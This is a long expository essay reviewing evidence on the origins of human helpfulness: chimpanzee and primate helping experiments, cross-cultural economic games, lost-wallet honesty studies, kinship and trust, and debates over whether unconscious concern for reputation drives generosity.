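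Genes can also affect how much teaching and praise a child gets. A toddler who is sociable partly because of her genes may follow her father around the kitchen, and so get more chances to help and hear more praise than a shy one. Twin studies would count the resulting difference in helpfulness as genetic. Their estimates are also reliable only if parents don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, or rate them as more alike than they are. Twin studies are therefore good evidence that children's helpfulness doesn't depend on upbringing alone, but they can't show that the motive to help is innate.

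### Chimpanzees that help and chimpanzees that don't

In 2005, Joan Silk and colleagues let chimpanzees choose between two options that brought them the same food, one of which also fed a familiar chimpanzee in the next enclosure. The chimpanzees chose the generous option no more often when the other chimpanzee was there than when the enclosure was empty, so they seemed not to care whether their companion was fed.

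Two years later, *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children* (Warneken, Hare and colleagues, 2007) reported very different behaviour at a sanctuary in Uganda. When a person reached through the bars for a stick that only the chimpanzees could get, the chimpanzees handed it over about as readily as 18-month-old children did in a similar test, whether or not they got a reward. They kept helping when it took more effort. In a third experiment, chimpanzees used a skill they had just learned to help an unrelated chimpanzee get food. *With a Little Help from a Friend* adds that the chimpanzees barely knew the people they helped and had never depended on them for food, which makes repayment a less likely motive.

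One explanation for the contrast is that chimpanzees respond to visible signs of a goal. A person who stretches an arm towards a stick shows what she wants, while a chimpanzee waiting in the next enclosure may not. In *Chimpanzees Help Each Other upon Request*, Yamamoto, Humle and Tanaka (2009) gave one chimpanzee a task that required a stick and its neighbour a task that required a straw, but supplied each with the other's tool. The chimpanzees handed tools over, mostly when the partner asked. Another explanation is that food on offer makes chimpanzees think only of their own share. In the third Ugandan experiment, the helper's action led to food for another chimpanzee but none for the helper.

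The food-choice task may also underestimate generosity. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes a version that placed the two animals closer together, in which chimpanzees sometimes chose the generous option. Five-year-old children did not choose it in the same experiment, but hardly anyone would conclude that five-year-olds never care about others.

Chimpanzees may not help for the same reasons as children. In 2021, Hepach and colleagues reported that chimpanzees, unlike toddlers, seemed more satisfied when they had provided the help themselves than when a third party had. In another experiment, the recipient reached for a tool that didn't work. Chimpanzees handed it over, but three-year-olds fetched the tool that the recipient needed. Chimpanzees may help partly to make or keep friends, which would give them a reason to help in person and to hand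 over what the recipient asks for. If so, they help to get something in return, though perhaps without calculating it.

### Other primates

Chimpanzees are often no more generous than monkeys, even though they are more closely related to humans, which suggests that helpfulness does not depend mainly on how close a species is to us. Silk and House (2011), in *Evolutionary Foundations of Human Prosocial Sentiments*, reviewed the experiments and found that capuchin and marmoset monkeys gave food to others in tasks where chimpanzees and tamarins did not do so consistently.

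In 2014, Judith Burkart and colleagues compared many primate species on a task in which an animal could make food available to the rest of its group but got none itself. The best predictor of a species' generosity was how much individuals other than the mother helped to care for infants. Marmosets, tamarins and humans all raise their young this way, while chimpanzee mothers receive little help. The researchers therefore argued that shared childcare led our ancestors to become unusually ready to help without being asked.

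The tamarins in Burkart's study were generous, as this explanation predicts, but those in the earlier experiments were inconsistent. Comparing species also provides less independent evidence than the number of species suggests, because marmosets and tamarins inherited shared childcare from a common ancestor. Shared childcare has so few separate origins that some other feature of these animals' lives could explain the pattern. Even so, the hypothesis explains why a small monkey might be more willing to give food than our closest living relatives are.

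### Does helping come before concern for reputation?

Children begin to help at about 14 to 18 months, but there is no good evidence that they adjust their behaviour to protect their reputation before about five, so simple helping seems to come first. Chimpanzees also help, and in Engelmann's study they behaved the same whether or not an observer was present. This kind of help therefore doesn't appear to require a concern for reputation.

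If toddlers helped only for approval, they should help less when the recipient won't find out or say thank you, but they don't seem to. It is more plausible that praise strengthens a motive that doesn't depend on it. Toddlers might still want approval before they can manage what others think of them. *Beyond Good and Evil* notes that some researchers attribute strategic motives, such as affiliation and reputation, even to the earliest helping, and proposes that children have several motives from the start.

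It is much less certain whether sharing that requires children to give something up also comes before concern for their reputation. Some infants hand over food before the age of two, but five-year-olds keep most of their stickers and are already more generous when someone can see them. A wish to look good may therefore explain much of older children's generosity, even though it wasn't what first led them to help.

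Reputation could have played a part in human evolution even if toddlers take no interest in their own. A helpful child may be easier to love and more welcome in the group long before she understands why, even if she only wants the man to get his peg back.

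## What is shared across societies, and what varies?

Toddlers start to help before they know much about local customs. By adulthood, people have learned what those around them expect, which may differ between societies. Most of the adults in the experiments described so far lived in industrialised countries, and many were students, so these experiments can't show how much of human generosity is common to everyone.

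### The ultimatum game in 15 small societies

In 1996, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran the ultimatum game with the Machiguenga, who farm small forest clearings in the Peruvian Amazon. They offered 26% of the money on average, and the recipients turned down only one offer. Students in Los Angeles who played under the same rules offered 48%.

To find out whether this result was a fluke, field researchers took the game to 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and farmers. They played for at least a day's wage. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, found much more variation than earlier researchers had found among students, whose average offers are usually between 40% and 50%. Some of their results were:

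| Society | Way of life | Average offer | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | Whale hunting and trade | 57% | Not comparable (recipients saw invented offers) |
| Aché, Paraguay | Farming, some foraging | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Orma, Kenya | Herding | 44% | 2 of 56 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | Foraging and gardening | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | Forest farming | 37% | 0 of 70 |
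| Hadza, Tanzania | Foraging | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | Forest farming | 26% | 1 of 21 |

Proposers may have made these offers to avoid rejection rather than out of generosity. If recipients always accept 40% but accept 10% only two times in three, both offers earn the proposer an average of 60% of the money. For each society with suitable data, the researchers used the rejections to calculate which offer would have earned proposers the most. The Hadza offered about that amount. Most other groups offered more, but they may have done so because they overestimated the risk of rejection.

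Even in the dictator game, people in the three societies that played it gave away 20% to 32% of the money on average. Few people gave nothing, although that is the most common choice among students. People in all 15 societies behaved as if they cared about more than money.

### Markets and world religions

Henrich and colleagues ranked the societies in two ways. The first was by how much people's livelihoods depended on cooperation outside the immediate family. The Lamalera ranked highest because they hunt whales in large crews, while Machiguenga families mostly provide for themselves. The second ranking combined market trade, settlement size and political complexity. Together, the two rankings accounted for 47% of the variation between societies' average offers. But the rankings were subjective. For most of them, the field researchers lined up and swapped places until everyone agreed on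 the order.

A second project used a better measure of market trade, the share of its calories that a household buys. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich, 2010) reports results from more than 2,000 people in 15 populations, ten of them new. Average gifts in the dictator game ranged from 26% to 47% of the stake. Henrich estimates that people in a community that buys all its food would give about 17 percentage points more than people in one that buys none.

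His explanation is that trade with strangers works better where people expect fair treatment. Communities that developed norms of fairness could trade more, and their members came to value fairness for its own sake. But trade could also expand among people who are already fair, and the data can't show which came first. The pattern also has exceptions, since the Au and the Sursurunga, another population in Papua New Guinea, gave a lot although they bought little food.

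Another difficulty is that trade predicts the behaviour of societies better than that of individuals. In the first project, people who worked for wages did not reliably offer more than neighbours who didn't, except among the Orma. Tsimane villages close to the market town were no more generous than remote ones. Fantino, Fantino and Kennelly recommended more comparisons between people of the same culture with and without exposure to markets. Henrich answers that norms belong to communities, so someone who never trades may still learn a norm from neighbours who do. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because it leaves only 15 populations to compare.

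The evidence on religion is weaker. Henrich suggested that Christianity and Islam encourage fairness towards strangers through shared rituals and beliefs, such as in hell. Their followers offered about 6 percentage points more in the dictator game and 10 more in the ultimatum game than followers of local religions or none. But 89% of participants belonged to a world religion, and the rest were concentrated in a few places. None of the Hadza belonged to one, for example, so the effect of religion is hard to separate from other ways the Hadza differ from other groups. The effect disappeared when the analysis allowed for differences between continents, and Henrich calls the conclusion tentative.

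### Did everyone play the same game?

People in different societies may also have understood the games differently. Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes, but also weird experiments*, point out that nobody in ordinary life gets free money to share with someone they know nothing about, so players have to guess whose money it is. The Lamalera, who hunt together, may have seen it as joint property, while the Machiguenga, who farm alone, may have seen it as their own. Two people with the same sense of fairness would then divide it differently.

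Participants' own remarks support this. The Orma likened the public goods game to a *harambee*, a collection for a local road or school, and called it "the harambee game". Richer households are supposed to give more to a *harambee*, and richer Orma men contributed more in the game. They did not offer more in the ultimatum game, which reminded nobody of a *harambee*. The researcher working with the Aché had explained the ultimatum game by comparing it to how the Aché share the fat of game animals, which may have encouraged their nearly equal offers.

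Baumard and Sperber propose telling people in each society where the money came from and how the players are related, then seeing whether the differences remain, which would be a good test. But even if people everywhere had the same sense of fairness and differed only in their guesses about ownership, they would still have learned those guesses from the life around them. A stranger with no claim to the money would still receive far more in one place than in another.

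Henrich also says that cash and anonymity probably bring to mind norms for dealing with strangers in markets. A low offer is therefore weak evidence that someone is ungenerous to her neighbours.

### Most of the variation is between neighbours

Averages can exaggerate the differences between societies. In the first project, people's society accounted for only about 12% of the variation in individual offers, so the typical difference between two people from different societies was about 7% larger than between two people from the same society.

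Falk and colleagues (2018) found a similar pattern in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, which surveyed people in 76 countries about their altruism, trust and willingness to return favours. Average answers differed between countries, but people within a country differed from each other much more. Some of the variation between individuals is measurement error, which largely cancels out in a country's average, so this comparison probably understates the relative size of the differences between countries. The survey also relied on what people said they would do.

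Behavior also varies within societies. The Achuar and Quichua of one Ecuadorian community intermarry and were paired with each other at random, yet the Achuar offered 43% and the Quichua 25%. Critics of the project cited large differences between communities within a single society to question its emphasis on culture. Henrich (2012) replied that his team had also found such differences, and that these fit his theory because a village can have its own norms.

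### Lost wallets in 40 countries

Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, in *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), tested honesty outside the laboratory with lost wallets. Their assistants walked into banks, museums, police stations and similar places in 355 cities, gave an employee a wallet they claimed to have found outside, and left in a hurry. According to The Economist, the wallet was a transparent card case containing a key, a shopping list and business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Some wallets also held the equivalent of $13.45.

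In a study of 17,303 lost wallets across 40 countries, employees were more likely to contact the owner if the wallet contained money. According to Silicon Canals, they did so for about 40% of wallets without money and 51% of those with money. Shaul Shalvi, a researcher who was not involved, told Scientific American that the same pattern appeared in 38 of the 40 countries. The rate rose again when the team tried a larger sum in a few countries. If people were weighing honesty against profit, they should have reported fewer of the wallets with money. Neither economists nor members of the public had predicted that they would report more.

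*Around the globe, financial temptation increases civic honesty* (Bownds, 2019) quotes the researchers' summary, which attributes the result to a combination of altruism and a dislike of seeing oneself as a thief. Keeping a wallet hardly feels like theft unless it has money in it. When the team left out the key in a few countries, people reported fewer wallets. This is evidence of altruism, because the key is useful only to the owner. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Cohn emphasised self-image, saying that it matters more to people than a short-term gain. The data don't seem to justify giving self-image priority over concern for the owner, since both motives become stronger when there is more to lose.

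The employees also differed from someone who finds a wallet in an empty street, because a stranger had just handed them the wallet and knew they had it. Ethics Unwrapped suggests that this stranger's apparent honesty may have encouraged them to be honest too.

Average reporting rates differed greatly between countries, with Switzerland and Norway the highest and China and Morocco the lowest. But the researchers counted a wallet as reported only if someone emailed the owner, and writing to a stranger is a more normal part of work in some countries than in others. An employee might instead put the wallet in a drawer and wait for the owner to come back. When Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment in China in 2023, they found that many employees who sent no email had still kept the wallet safe.

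This is a serious objection to ranking countries by honesty, but a much weaker one to the finding that money had an effect, because employees in the same country had the same email habits whether or not the wallet contained cash.

### Punishing the mean and the generous

People also differ in whom they will punish. Henrich's second project included a game in which a third player could pay to punish someone who had divided money unfairly. If the sum to be divided was $100, the third player had $50 and could give up $10 of it to take $30 from the divider.

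In this game and in the ultimatum game, people from larger communities were more willing to punish. Henrich estimates that, other things being equal, people in a community of 50 would most often let any offer pass, while people in one of 5,000 would most often punish anything less than an equal split. He argues that gossip is enough to keep people in line where everyone knows each other, but larger communities need punishment as well. This is evidence against the idea that everyone has the same inborn urge to punish cheats, although people in small communities may express disapproval in other ways.

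How often people punish generosity also varies from place to place. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter had students in cities around the world play a repeated public goods game in which they could fine each other. Students everywhere fined free-riders. In some cities, such as Muscat and Athens, they also often fined people who had contributed more than they did themselves, while students in Boston and Copenhagen rarely did so. Fines did less to raise contributions where generous players were often the targets. This kind of punishment was more common in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and had less confidence in the law. Some students may have been taking revenge on generous players they suspected of fining them earlier.

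The Au and their neighbours the Gnau rejected offers of more than half the money about as readily as low offers. In much of Melanesia, accepting a gift creates a strong obligation to repay it, perhaps at an inconvenient time, so people often refuse large gifts. A player who turned down 60% of the money may have wanted to avoid a debt, even though the game was anonymous and nobody could have collected it.

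### Small favours and shared values

Studies of how people share money with strangers may miss what people have most in common. *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale* (Rossi et al., 2023) analysed video recordings of everyday life among speakers of several unrelated languages. People constantly asked each other for small favours, such as passing a knife or moving over. People in every place complied far more often than they refused, and they usually gave a reason when they refused. Customs about sharing meat or spending money made little difference to whether people granted these small requests.

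Such favours require hardly any sacrifice, and most were between relatives and friends who would soon need something themselves, so we can learn little from the recordings about how people treat strangers. They do suggest that toddlers' readiness to hand back a peg persists into adulthood in all of these societies, even though the adults play economic games differently.

People also seem to agree about which kinds of behaviour are good. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) searched anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies for moral judgements of cooperative acts, such as helping relatives, returning favours, dividing resources fairly and respecting other people's property. Almost all the judgements it found were favourable.

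This leaves a lot of room for disagreement. Two societies may both approve of loyalty to relatives and of fairness to strangers, but differ over which matters more when an official could give a job to his cousin. They may also cooperate in different activities. *The Origins and Psychology of Human Cooperation* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2021) mentions groups that cooperate only in warfare and fishing, while others just downstream cooperate only in building houses and holding rituals. And people can approve of an act without doing it themselves.

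### How children come to share like the adults around them

If norms cause adults to differ between societies, young children should differ less than older ones. House and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Ontogeny of prosocial behavior across diverse societies*. Children from very different communities chose whether to keep all of some food or share it equally with another child. Young children behaved similarly in every community, and sharing became less common as they approached middle childhood. After that, children's choices increasingly differed between societies and came to resemble those of adults in their own community. The differences between societies were smaller when sharing required no sacrifice.

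House and colleagues (2020) also asked adults and children in several societies what the right choice was. Adults shared more in societies where people thought sharing was right. In another part of the study, children heard that a particular choice was right or wrong before they made their own. Children became more responsive to these messages in middle childhood, at about the age when children's choices start to differ between societies. This experiment provides better evidence than the timing alone, because the researchers controlled what the children heard.

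*The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* (Blake et al., 2015) reports an experiment in which a child could accept or reject an unequal division of sweets between herself and another child. If she rejected it, neither child got any. In all seven societies, children came to reject divisions that gave them less than the other child. Older children in only some of the societies also rejected divisions that gave them more. Resentment at being worse off seems to develop almost everywhere, but the willingness to give up an unfair advantage may depend on what children learn.

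### Strong families and trust in strangers

Much of what children learn about helping is whom they owe it to. In societies with intensive kinship, people live with or near their extended family, often marry cousins, and rely on relatives for work, protection and support in old age. Elsewhere, couples set up their own households and depend more on unrelated people and on institutions.

Enke (2019), in *Kinship, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Moral Systems*, linked anthropologists' records of traditional family life to modern surveys. People whose ancestors had tight kinship systems tend to put more weight on loyalty to their group and to trust strangers less relative to people they know. Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation*, traced part of this difference to the medieval Western Church, which weakened large family networks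 by banning marriage between cousins. Populations with a longer history under that Church now have weaker kinship ties and trust strangers more. The researchers found similar patterns across regions within Europe.

These are correlations across many centuries, and the regions also differ in wealth, government and schooling, so kinship may be only one of several connected causes. Nor do the results show that some peoples are kinder than others, because someone who distrusts strangers may do far more for her cousins than a person in Zurich would. People everywhere seem to favour some group, since favouritism towards compatriots was similar across 42 nations.

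### What games miss about foragers

Researchers are especially interested in foragers because humans lived by hunting and gathering for most of their history. The Hadza and the Aché both share meat widely, but the Aché offered nearly half the money in the ultimatum game, while the Hadza offered only a third.

Henrich and colleagues suggest that the Aché and the Hadza share for different reasons. A successful Aché hunter often leaves his catch outside the camp for others to find, to avoid seeming boastful. Hadza hunters sometimes wait until dark to sneak meat into their shelters, because others will demand a share and will gossip about or shun a man who refuses. An anonymous game removes those demands, so a Hadza player can keep money he would be pressed to share in camp. If this is right, the game measured how willing the Hadza are to share without such pressure, but it would badly underestimate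 how much food they give each other.

Games are also a poor guide to which individuals are the most helpful. In *Collective Action in Action* (2008), Gurven and Winking compared Tsimane villagers' choices in several games with how much they helped and shared in ordinary life. People who gave more in the games were not consistently more generous outside them. Giving money to a stranger and sharing fish with neighbours may depend on different habits.

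A person's generosity in these games may depend on the people she lives with. In the ultimatum game, the largest Hadza camp offered 40%, compared with 27% in the small camps, although people often move between camps. Smith and colleagues (2018) later ran a public goods game with the Hadza over several years. The contributions of a person's current campmates predicted her own contribution better than her contribution in an earlier year did. This looks more like adjustment to others than a fixed trait, although people may also choose to live with those who are about as cooperative as they are at the time.

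### What the variation counts against

These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that people everywhere are equally generous to strangers. Henrich goes further, arguing that kindness to strangers can't come directly from misapplying instincts for dealing with relatives and long-term partners to modern life. He points out that people in the smallest communities, whose lives are most like those of our ancestors, showed relatively little concern for fairness to anonymous people.

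Cognition and Culture's *Are variations in economic games really caused by culture?* calls this conclusion premature. An inborn sense of fairness that takes account of ownership, effort and friendship would also lead people in different places to divide resources differently. So variation isn't evidence against an inborn capacity that responds to local conditions. Children may be born ready to learn how much to share and with whom, much as some songbirds must hear song before they can sing. If so, we would expect children to start out alike and later follow local norms, as they do.

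But the capacity to learn norms does not by itself make people want to help. Henrich and Muthukrishna point out that reputation and punishment can sustain almost any costly custom, including food taboos and foot-binding. A child who is good at learning norms will become generous only if the people around her value generosity. Yet small favours are similarly common across societies, and many societies approve of cooperation. These findings suggest that people are also born with some inclination to help, or that no society can do without helping.

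Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann, in *Cooperation in large-scale human societies* (2021), give learned values a smaller role. They argue that people deal with non-relatives largely out of self-interest, and that the way people make decisions has probably changed little since farming began. As societies grew, people changed the rules so that cooperating remained in their own interest. For example, a village that fines anyone who takes too much water can get people to use it carefully even if no one cares about their neighbours' crops.

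Such rules surely explain a lot of everyday cooperation, but they don't easily explain why people share money in an anonymous dictator game, where no rule rewards it. The children of immigrants may offer a better test, because they live under the same laws as their classmates but learn different values at home. Schulz and colleagues found that in Europe, those whose parents came from countries with intensive kinship tended to trust strangers less. Shared laws can't explain this difference, though these children's families may still give them practical reasons to be cautious.

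## Could concern for reputation drive people who are unaware of it?

People in many societies share money in anonymous games, even though the rules don't reward sharing and nobody will think better of them for it. Some writers believe these people are still seeking a good reputation without knowing it. If so, someone who sincerely says she helps because she cares may be wrong about her motive.

### Fooling oneself to fool others

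In 1976, five years after publishing his theory of reciprocity, Robert Trivers suggested why natural selection might favour self-deception. When animals deceive each other, those that can spot a deception have an advantage. A person who knows she is lying may look nervous, or hesitate while she keeps her story straight. If she believes the story, she has no reason to do either. Observers think less of donors who seem to want credit, so people who want admiration for their kindness would likewise do best to believe that they only want to help.

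Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested part of this idea in 2019. Their participants took an intelligence test, and some learned that they could later earn money by persuading other people that they had done well. These participants became more confident that they had done well, and greater confidence made people more persuasive. The experiment was about intelligence rather than kindness, but people can probably deceive themselves at least as easily about their motives, which no one scores.

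In *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson apply the idea to much of everyday life. They point out that donors give more when they are watched or asked, and rarely check how much good their gifts do. They argue that donors who mainly wanted to help would check. But empathy could also explain why donors don't, since someone who feels sorry for a particular child is thinking about that child and may not think to compare charities. Similarly, in Dovidio's experiment, empathy made participants more likely to help with the problem that had aroused it, but not with a different one.

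The journalist Will Storr goes further in *The Status Game*. He describes religions as "virtue games", in which people win status by being conspicuously dutiful, obedient and moralistic, and he thinks much of ordinary morality works the same way. He argues that people don't notice they are competing because their brains make them see themselves as "moral heroes". He also argues that good deeds feel good even in private because we enjoy the approval of an imaginary audience, so his theory can cover anonymous giving too.

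### Does generosity bring status?

Generous people often gain status, and Storr's view would make little sense if they didn't. In *Giving for Glory in Social Dilemmas*, Hardy and Van Vugt (2006) had 66 students play a public goods game in groups of three. In half of the groups, students then learned what each member had given. The most generous members of these groups gained the highest status, and in a later experiment students with high status gave more than those with low status. The first result is partly unsurprising, because two of the status questions were about how good each member was at earning money for the group.

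*Competitive Altruism* (Van Vugt, Roberts and Hardy, 2005) cites similar evidence from outside the laboratory. Among the Ache of Paraguay, people who share more than average in good times receive more food when they are ill or injured. The paper also notes that bystanders are less likely to help in an emergency when many other people are present, even though a larger audience should make helping more attractive. It attributes this to the helpers' anonymity in those experiments, which meant that helping could not improve their reputations.

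The clearest evidence that people give for show is that they give even when it does no good. *Cooperation for Reputation* (Van Vugt and Hardy, 2010) found that people contributed more in public than in private even when their group had already secured the benefit they were contributing to, or had no chance of securing it. Concern for the group can hardly explain this increase.

None of this shows that people are unaware of their concern for reputation. A student who gives more in front of her group may know why she does so. Hardy and Van Vugt, like Van Vugt and colleagues, say that the motive need not be conscious, but they rely on general research about how little people know of their own reasons.

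Batson found better evidence of self-deception. In experiments from the late 1990s, his team asked participants to assign one of two tasks to themselves and the other to a stranger. One task was much more attractive, and participants could toss a coin in private if they wanted to decide fairly. Those who tossed the coin gave themselves the better task far more than half the time. Many had apparently ignored the result or decided afterwards what heads meant. When participants sat in front of a mirror, those who tossed the coin assigned the tasks fairly. The bias seems to have depended on participants not examining their own behaviour too closely, as we would expect if they wanted to feel fair without giving up the better task.

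### Thirty-one organ donors

To support his view, Storr writes that only 31 of 11,672 organ donations in the United States were anonymous. He implies that hardly anyone gives an organ without wanting credit for it.

He does not name the study in that passage, but "anonymous" very probably has a technical meaning here. American transplant centres must report each donor's relationship to the recipient using 12 categories, one of which is "anonymous donation". *Living Non-Directed Organ Donation* (2015), from HRSA, the federal agency responsible for transplants, defines this as donation by a living person who is neither related to nor known by the recipient. A man who gives a kidney to a stranger therefore counts as an anonymous donor even if he tells everyone he knows.

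If Storr's figure uses this definition, it mainly shows that people give organs to their relatives and friends, as we would expect from the evidence on kinship. In *Factors Predicting Costly Altruism Amongst Potential Living Kidney Donors*, Somers, Williams and colleagues (2025) examined 500 questionnaires from a transplant centre. Potential donors were more likely to go through with the operation, rather than withdraw, if they were related to the recipient or saw them often.

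Hospitals also kept the number of anonymous donors low. According to HRSA, volunteers themselves pushed for hospitals to accept kidneys for strangers, while many transplant professionals doubted that these volunteers were psychologically stable. As more hospitals accepted them, the number grew. In 2014, 184 of 5,536 living kidney donors (3.3%) gave to a stranger, about twelve times the share in Storr's figure. HRSA also advises hospitals to turn down volunteers who want recognition or attention. Some will be accepted anyway, but people who give kidneys to strangers are still a poor example of status-seeking.

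Charitable gifts would have been a better example for Storr, because an anonymous donor to a charity is one whose name the charity withholds. AcaWiki's *A Signaling Explanation for Charity* summarises work by economists Amihai Glazer and Kai Konrad, who found that one Pittsburgh orchestra received only 29 anonymous gifts out of 2,240 in a year. Many donors may not have bothered to ask for anonymity. But gifts also clustered at the minimum needed for a higher donor category, which suggests that donors cared about the category. Some may have taken the thresholds as suggested amounts.

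### Outrage when nobody is watching

The psychologists Jillian Jordan and David Rand have proposed a more testable theory. Other people usually find out what we do, so it would make sense to behave by default as if our reputation were at stake. People might still behave this way in an anonymous experiment, even when they know that nobody will find out.

Jordan, Rand and two colleagues had already shown in 2016 that punishing selfish people can improve one's reputation. Participants who gave up money to punish someone for being selfish towards a third person were trusted more in a later game, and they justified that trust by returning more money. But observers paid less attention to punishment when they could see whether someone had shared their own money, because sharing is better evidence of trustworthiness.

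In 2020 Jordan and Rand used this result to test whether people respond to reputation even when they are anonymous. Anonymous participants learned that someone had been selfish, and some also had a chance to share their own money with another person. Someone who is angry only on the victim's behalf should be equally angry whether or not she can share. If her anger follows habits she formed around other people, she should be less angry when she can share, because sharing is a better way to look good and condemning others would add little. Participants who could share did report less outrage and were less willing to pay to punish.

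This test is ingenious because participants had no audience, and so no reason to calculate how punishing someone would affect their reputation. But there are other possible explanations. People who have just kept money for themselves may feel like hypocrites if they condemn someone else for doing it, or may sympathise with the temptation. Jordan and Rand found some evidence that these explanations were not enough, but could not rule them out. The chance to share reduced outrage but did not remove it, so much of people's anger may have nothing to do with reputation.

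### Helping without asking the price

People tend to prefer a friend who agrees to a favour before hearing what it is. Moshe Hoffman, Erez Yoeli and Martin Nowak showed in a 2015 model why agreeing this way might benefit the person who does it. Suppose Anna gains 1 unit from each round of her friendship with Ben, and each round has a 90% chance of leading to another, so the friendship is worth 10 units to her. In nine rounds out of ten, she would gain only 1 unit by letting Ben down, but in one in ten she would gain 20. If she checks the gain first, she will let him down when it is 20, because that is more than the friendship is worth.

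Suppose also that Ben gains 1 when Anna helps and loses 20 when she lets him down. If she checks every round, he loses 1.1 per round on average (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20), so he should leave as soon as he sees her checking. Anna would therefore get only one chance to betray him, and that round would be worth 2.9 to her on average (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20). She does better by helping without checking and keeping a friendship worth 10.

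Jordan, Hoffman, Nowak and Rand tested this idea in 2016. Participants could help someone at their own expense, and could first check exactly how much it would cost them. Some knew that a future partner would learn whether they had checked. These participants were more likely to help without checking, and their partners placed more trust in people who helped without checking than in people who checked and then helped. The trust was justified, because people who helped without checking also behaved more honestly later.

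Some apparently impulsive kindness is therefore for show. But helping without looking is an informative signal only because trustworthy people are less inclined to look. If everyone who helped without looking were pretending, partners would have no reason to trust them.

### Cooperation as a habit

Rand, Joshua Greene and Nowak proposed in 2012 that people learn to cooperate because it usually benefits them in daily life, and then cooperate automatically even when it doesn't. On this view, people should be more generous when they act on impulse than when they think first. The researchers tested this with a one-off public goods game in which each coin contributed returned half a coin to every player. They told some participants to decide within 10 seconds and others to wait at least that long. Those who had to hurry contributed more.

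Other researchers soon had trouble repeating this. In *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?*, Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester (2014) ran five experiments with online participants, and none found a reliable effect. In three experiments that followed the original procedure more and more closely, those who hurried gave an average of 23.1, 22.7 and 24.7 of their 40 cents, and those who waited gave 23.1, 24.6 and 22.3. Rand and his colleagues had suggested that people who often take part in such studies lose the habit of cooperating in them, but the fifth experiment used inexperienced participants and still found no effect. Confusion was also common. In the first experiment, only 10% of participants could correctly work out what each player would earn in a simple example.

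In 2017 Samantha Bouwmeester and colleagues published a replication from laboratories in several countries. Most participants who had to hurry missed the deadline. When the researchers included everyone, time pressure made practically no difference to generosity. When they excluded people who had broken the time limits, as the original analysis did, those who hurried looked more generous.

The second comparison is misleading if quick people are more generous to begin with. Suppose half of all people decide quickly and give 12 coins, while the other half decide slowly and give 8, whatever instructions they receive. Under time pressure, the slow half miss the deadline, and excluding them leaves an average of 12. In the group told to wait 10 seconds, nearly everyone can comply, so the average is 10. Time pressure seems to add 2 coins, although it hasn't changed what anyone gives.

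Later meta-analyses disagree about the wider theory. Rand found in 2016 that relying on intuition increased cooperation when cooperating could not benefit the participant. In 2020 Amanda Kvarven and colleagues found a weaker effect, which came entirely from a few experiments that encouraged participants to follow their emotions. Participants may have taken this encouragement as a hint to be kind. Speed seems to be a poor test of whether cooperation is a habit, and there seems to be little convincing evidence that people cooperate more on impulse.

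But people could have a habit of cooperating that persists even when they stop to think. To look for one, Alexander Peysakhovich and Rand first had some participants play prisoner's dilemmas that were likely to go on for many rounds, where cooperation was to their advantage, and others play games that usually ended quickly. Everyone then played one-off games with strangers. Those who had played the long games were more generous, even in the dictator game, where nobody could repay them.

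This is good evidence that people who learn to be generous where generosity is rewarded can remain generous where it isn't. It doesn't show how long the effect lasts, or whether participants had formed a habit or a new idea of what was normal in that laboratory. The long games also rewarded direct reciprocity rather than a good reputation, so we can only infer that a lifetime of being judged by others would have a similar effect.

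### The cheapest way to seem moral

Baumard, André and Sperber agree with Storr that people evolved to care about how others will judge them as partners. Unlike Storr, they argue that the most efficient way to get a good moral reputation is to be moral.

Suppose someone behaves well only when she has to. She gains 1 unit whenever she secretly cheats, and loses 50 if her partners find out and leave her. Cheating benefits her only if the chance of discovery is below 1 in 50. She would have to estimate that chance correctly every time, although gossip, unexpected witnesses and her own slips are hard to foresee. She would also have to keep up her act with people who have every reason to study her. The economist Robert Frank made a similar case in 1988, and he and his colleagues later found that after a conversation, strangers could predict better than chance who would cooperate with them. A person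 who simply wants to treat others fairly avoids these problems and gains partners, though she misses a few safe opportunities to cheat.

Trivers's self-deceiver and this fair-minded person may describe themselves in the same words. But when they could cheat safely, the fair-minded person will usually follow the rules, while the self-deceiver will find some reason why the rules do not apply in this case.

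One objection to Baumard and his colleagues is that selection might favour people who are sincerely fair most of the time but make exceptions when they have a good excuse or are very unlikely to be caught. Batson's coin-tossers behaved like this, as did the players who preferred not to find out how their choices would affect someone else. But someone who is always looking for exceptions resembles Anna checking what she could gain, and her friends may notice. Most people probably have both real moral motives and a weakness for convenient excuses. The balance between the two is an empirical question and probably differs from person to person.

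### What would count against an unconscious motive?

Storr's theory is hard to test because it can explain almost anything. Under the theory, a donor who gives publicly wants status, while one who gives secretly is enjoying the approval of an imaginary audience or expects the secret to come out. In *Masked Heroes*, Peacey and Sanders (2013) suggest another explanation for secret giving, which is that donors give up the prestige to signal that the charity is a good one. Among donations to runners in the London Marathon, anonymous gifts tended to be larger than public ones, and donors who gave just after an anonymous gift gave about 4% more than they would have after a public gift of the same size.

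Each of these explanations may be true of some donors. But the theory makes predictions only if its supporters say what the hidden motive responds to, such as the chance of being seen, the value of a good name, the availability of an excuse, or other opportunities to look good. Jordan and Rand's version does this, and it would have been wrong if people had been just as angry whether or not they could share.

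Three other results would count against an unconscious reputational motive: people ignoring good excuses, people choosing the help that did the most good over equally demanding help that observers admired more, and people staying generous after years in a place where nobody remembered who had been kind. The evidence on the first is mixed. Many people in economic games take an excuse when they get one, but Batson's participants who felt empathy helped about as readily with an excuse as without one. Toddlers also help well before there is good evidence that they manage their reputations. An unconscious wish to look good explains some behaviour well, including fairness that disappears when people can avoid learning the facts, but it explains help that comes from sympathy less well.

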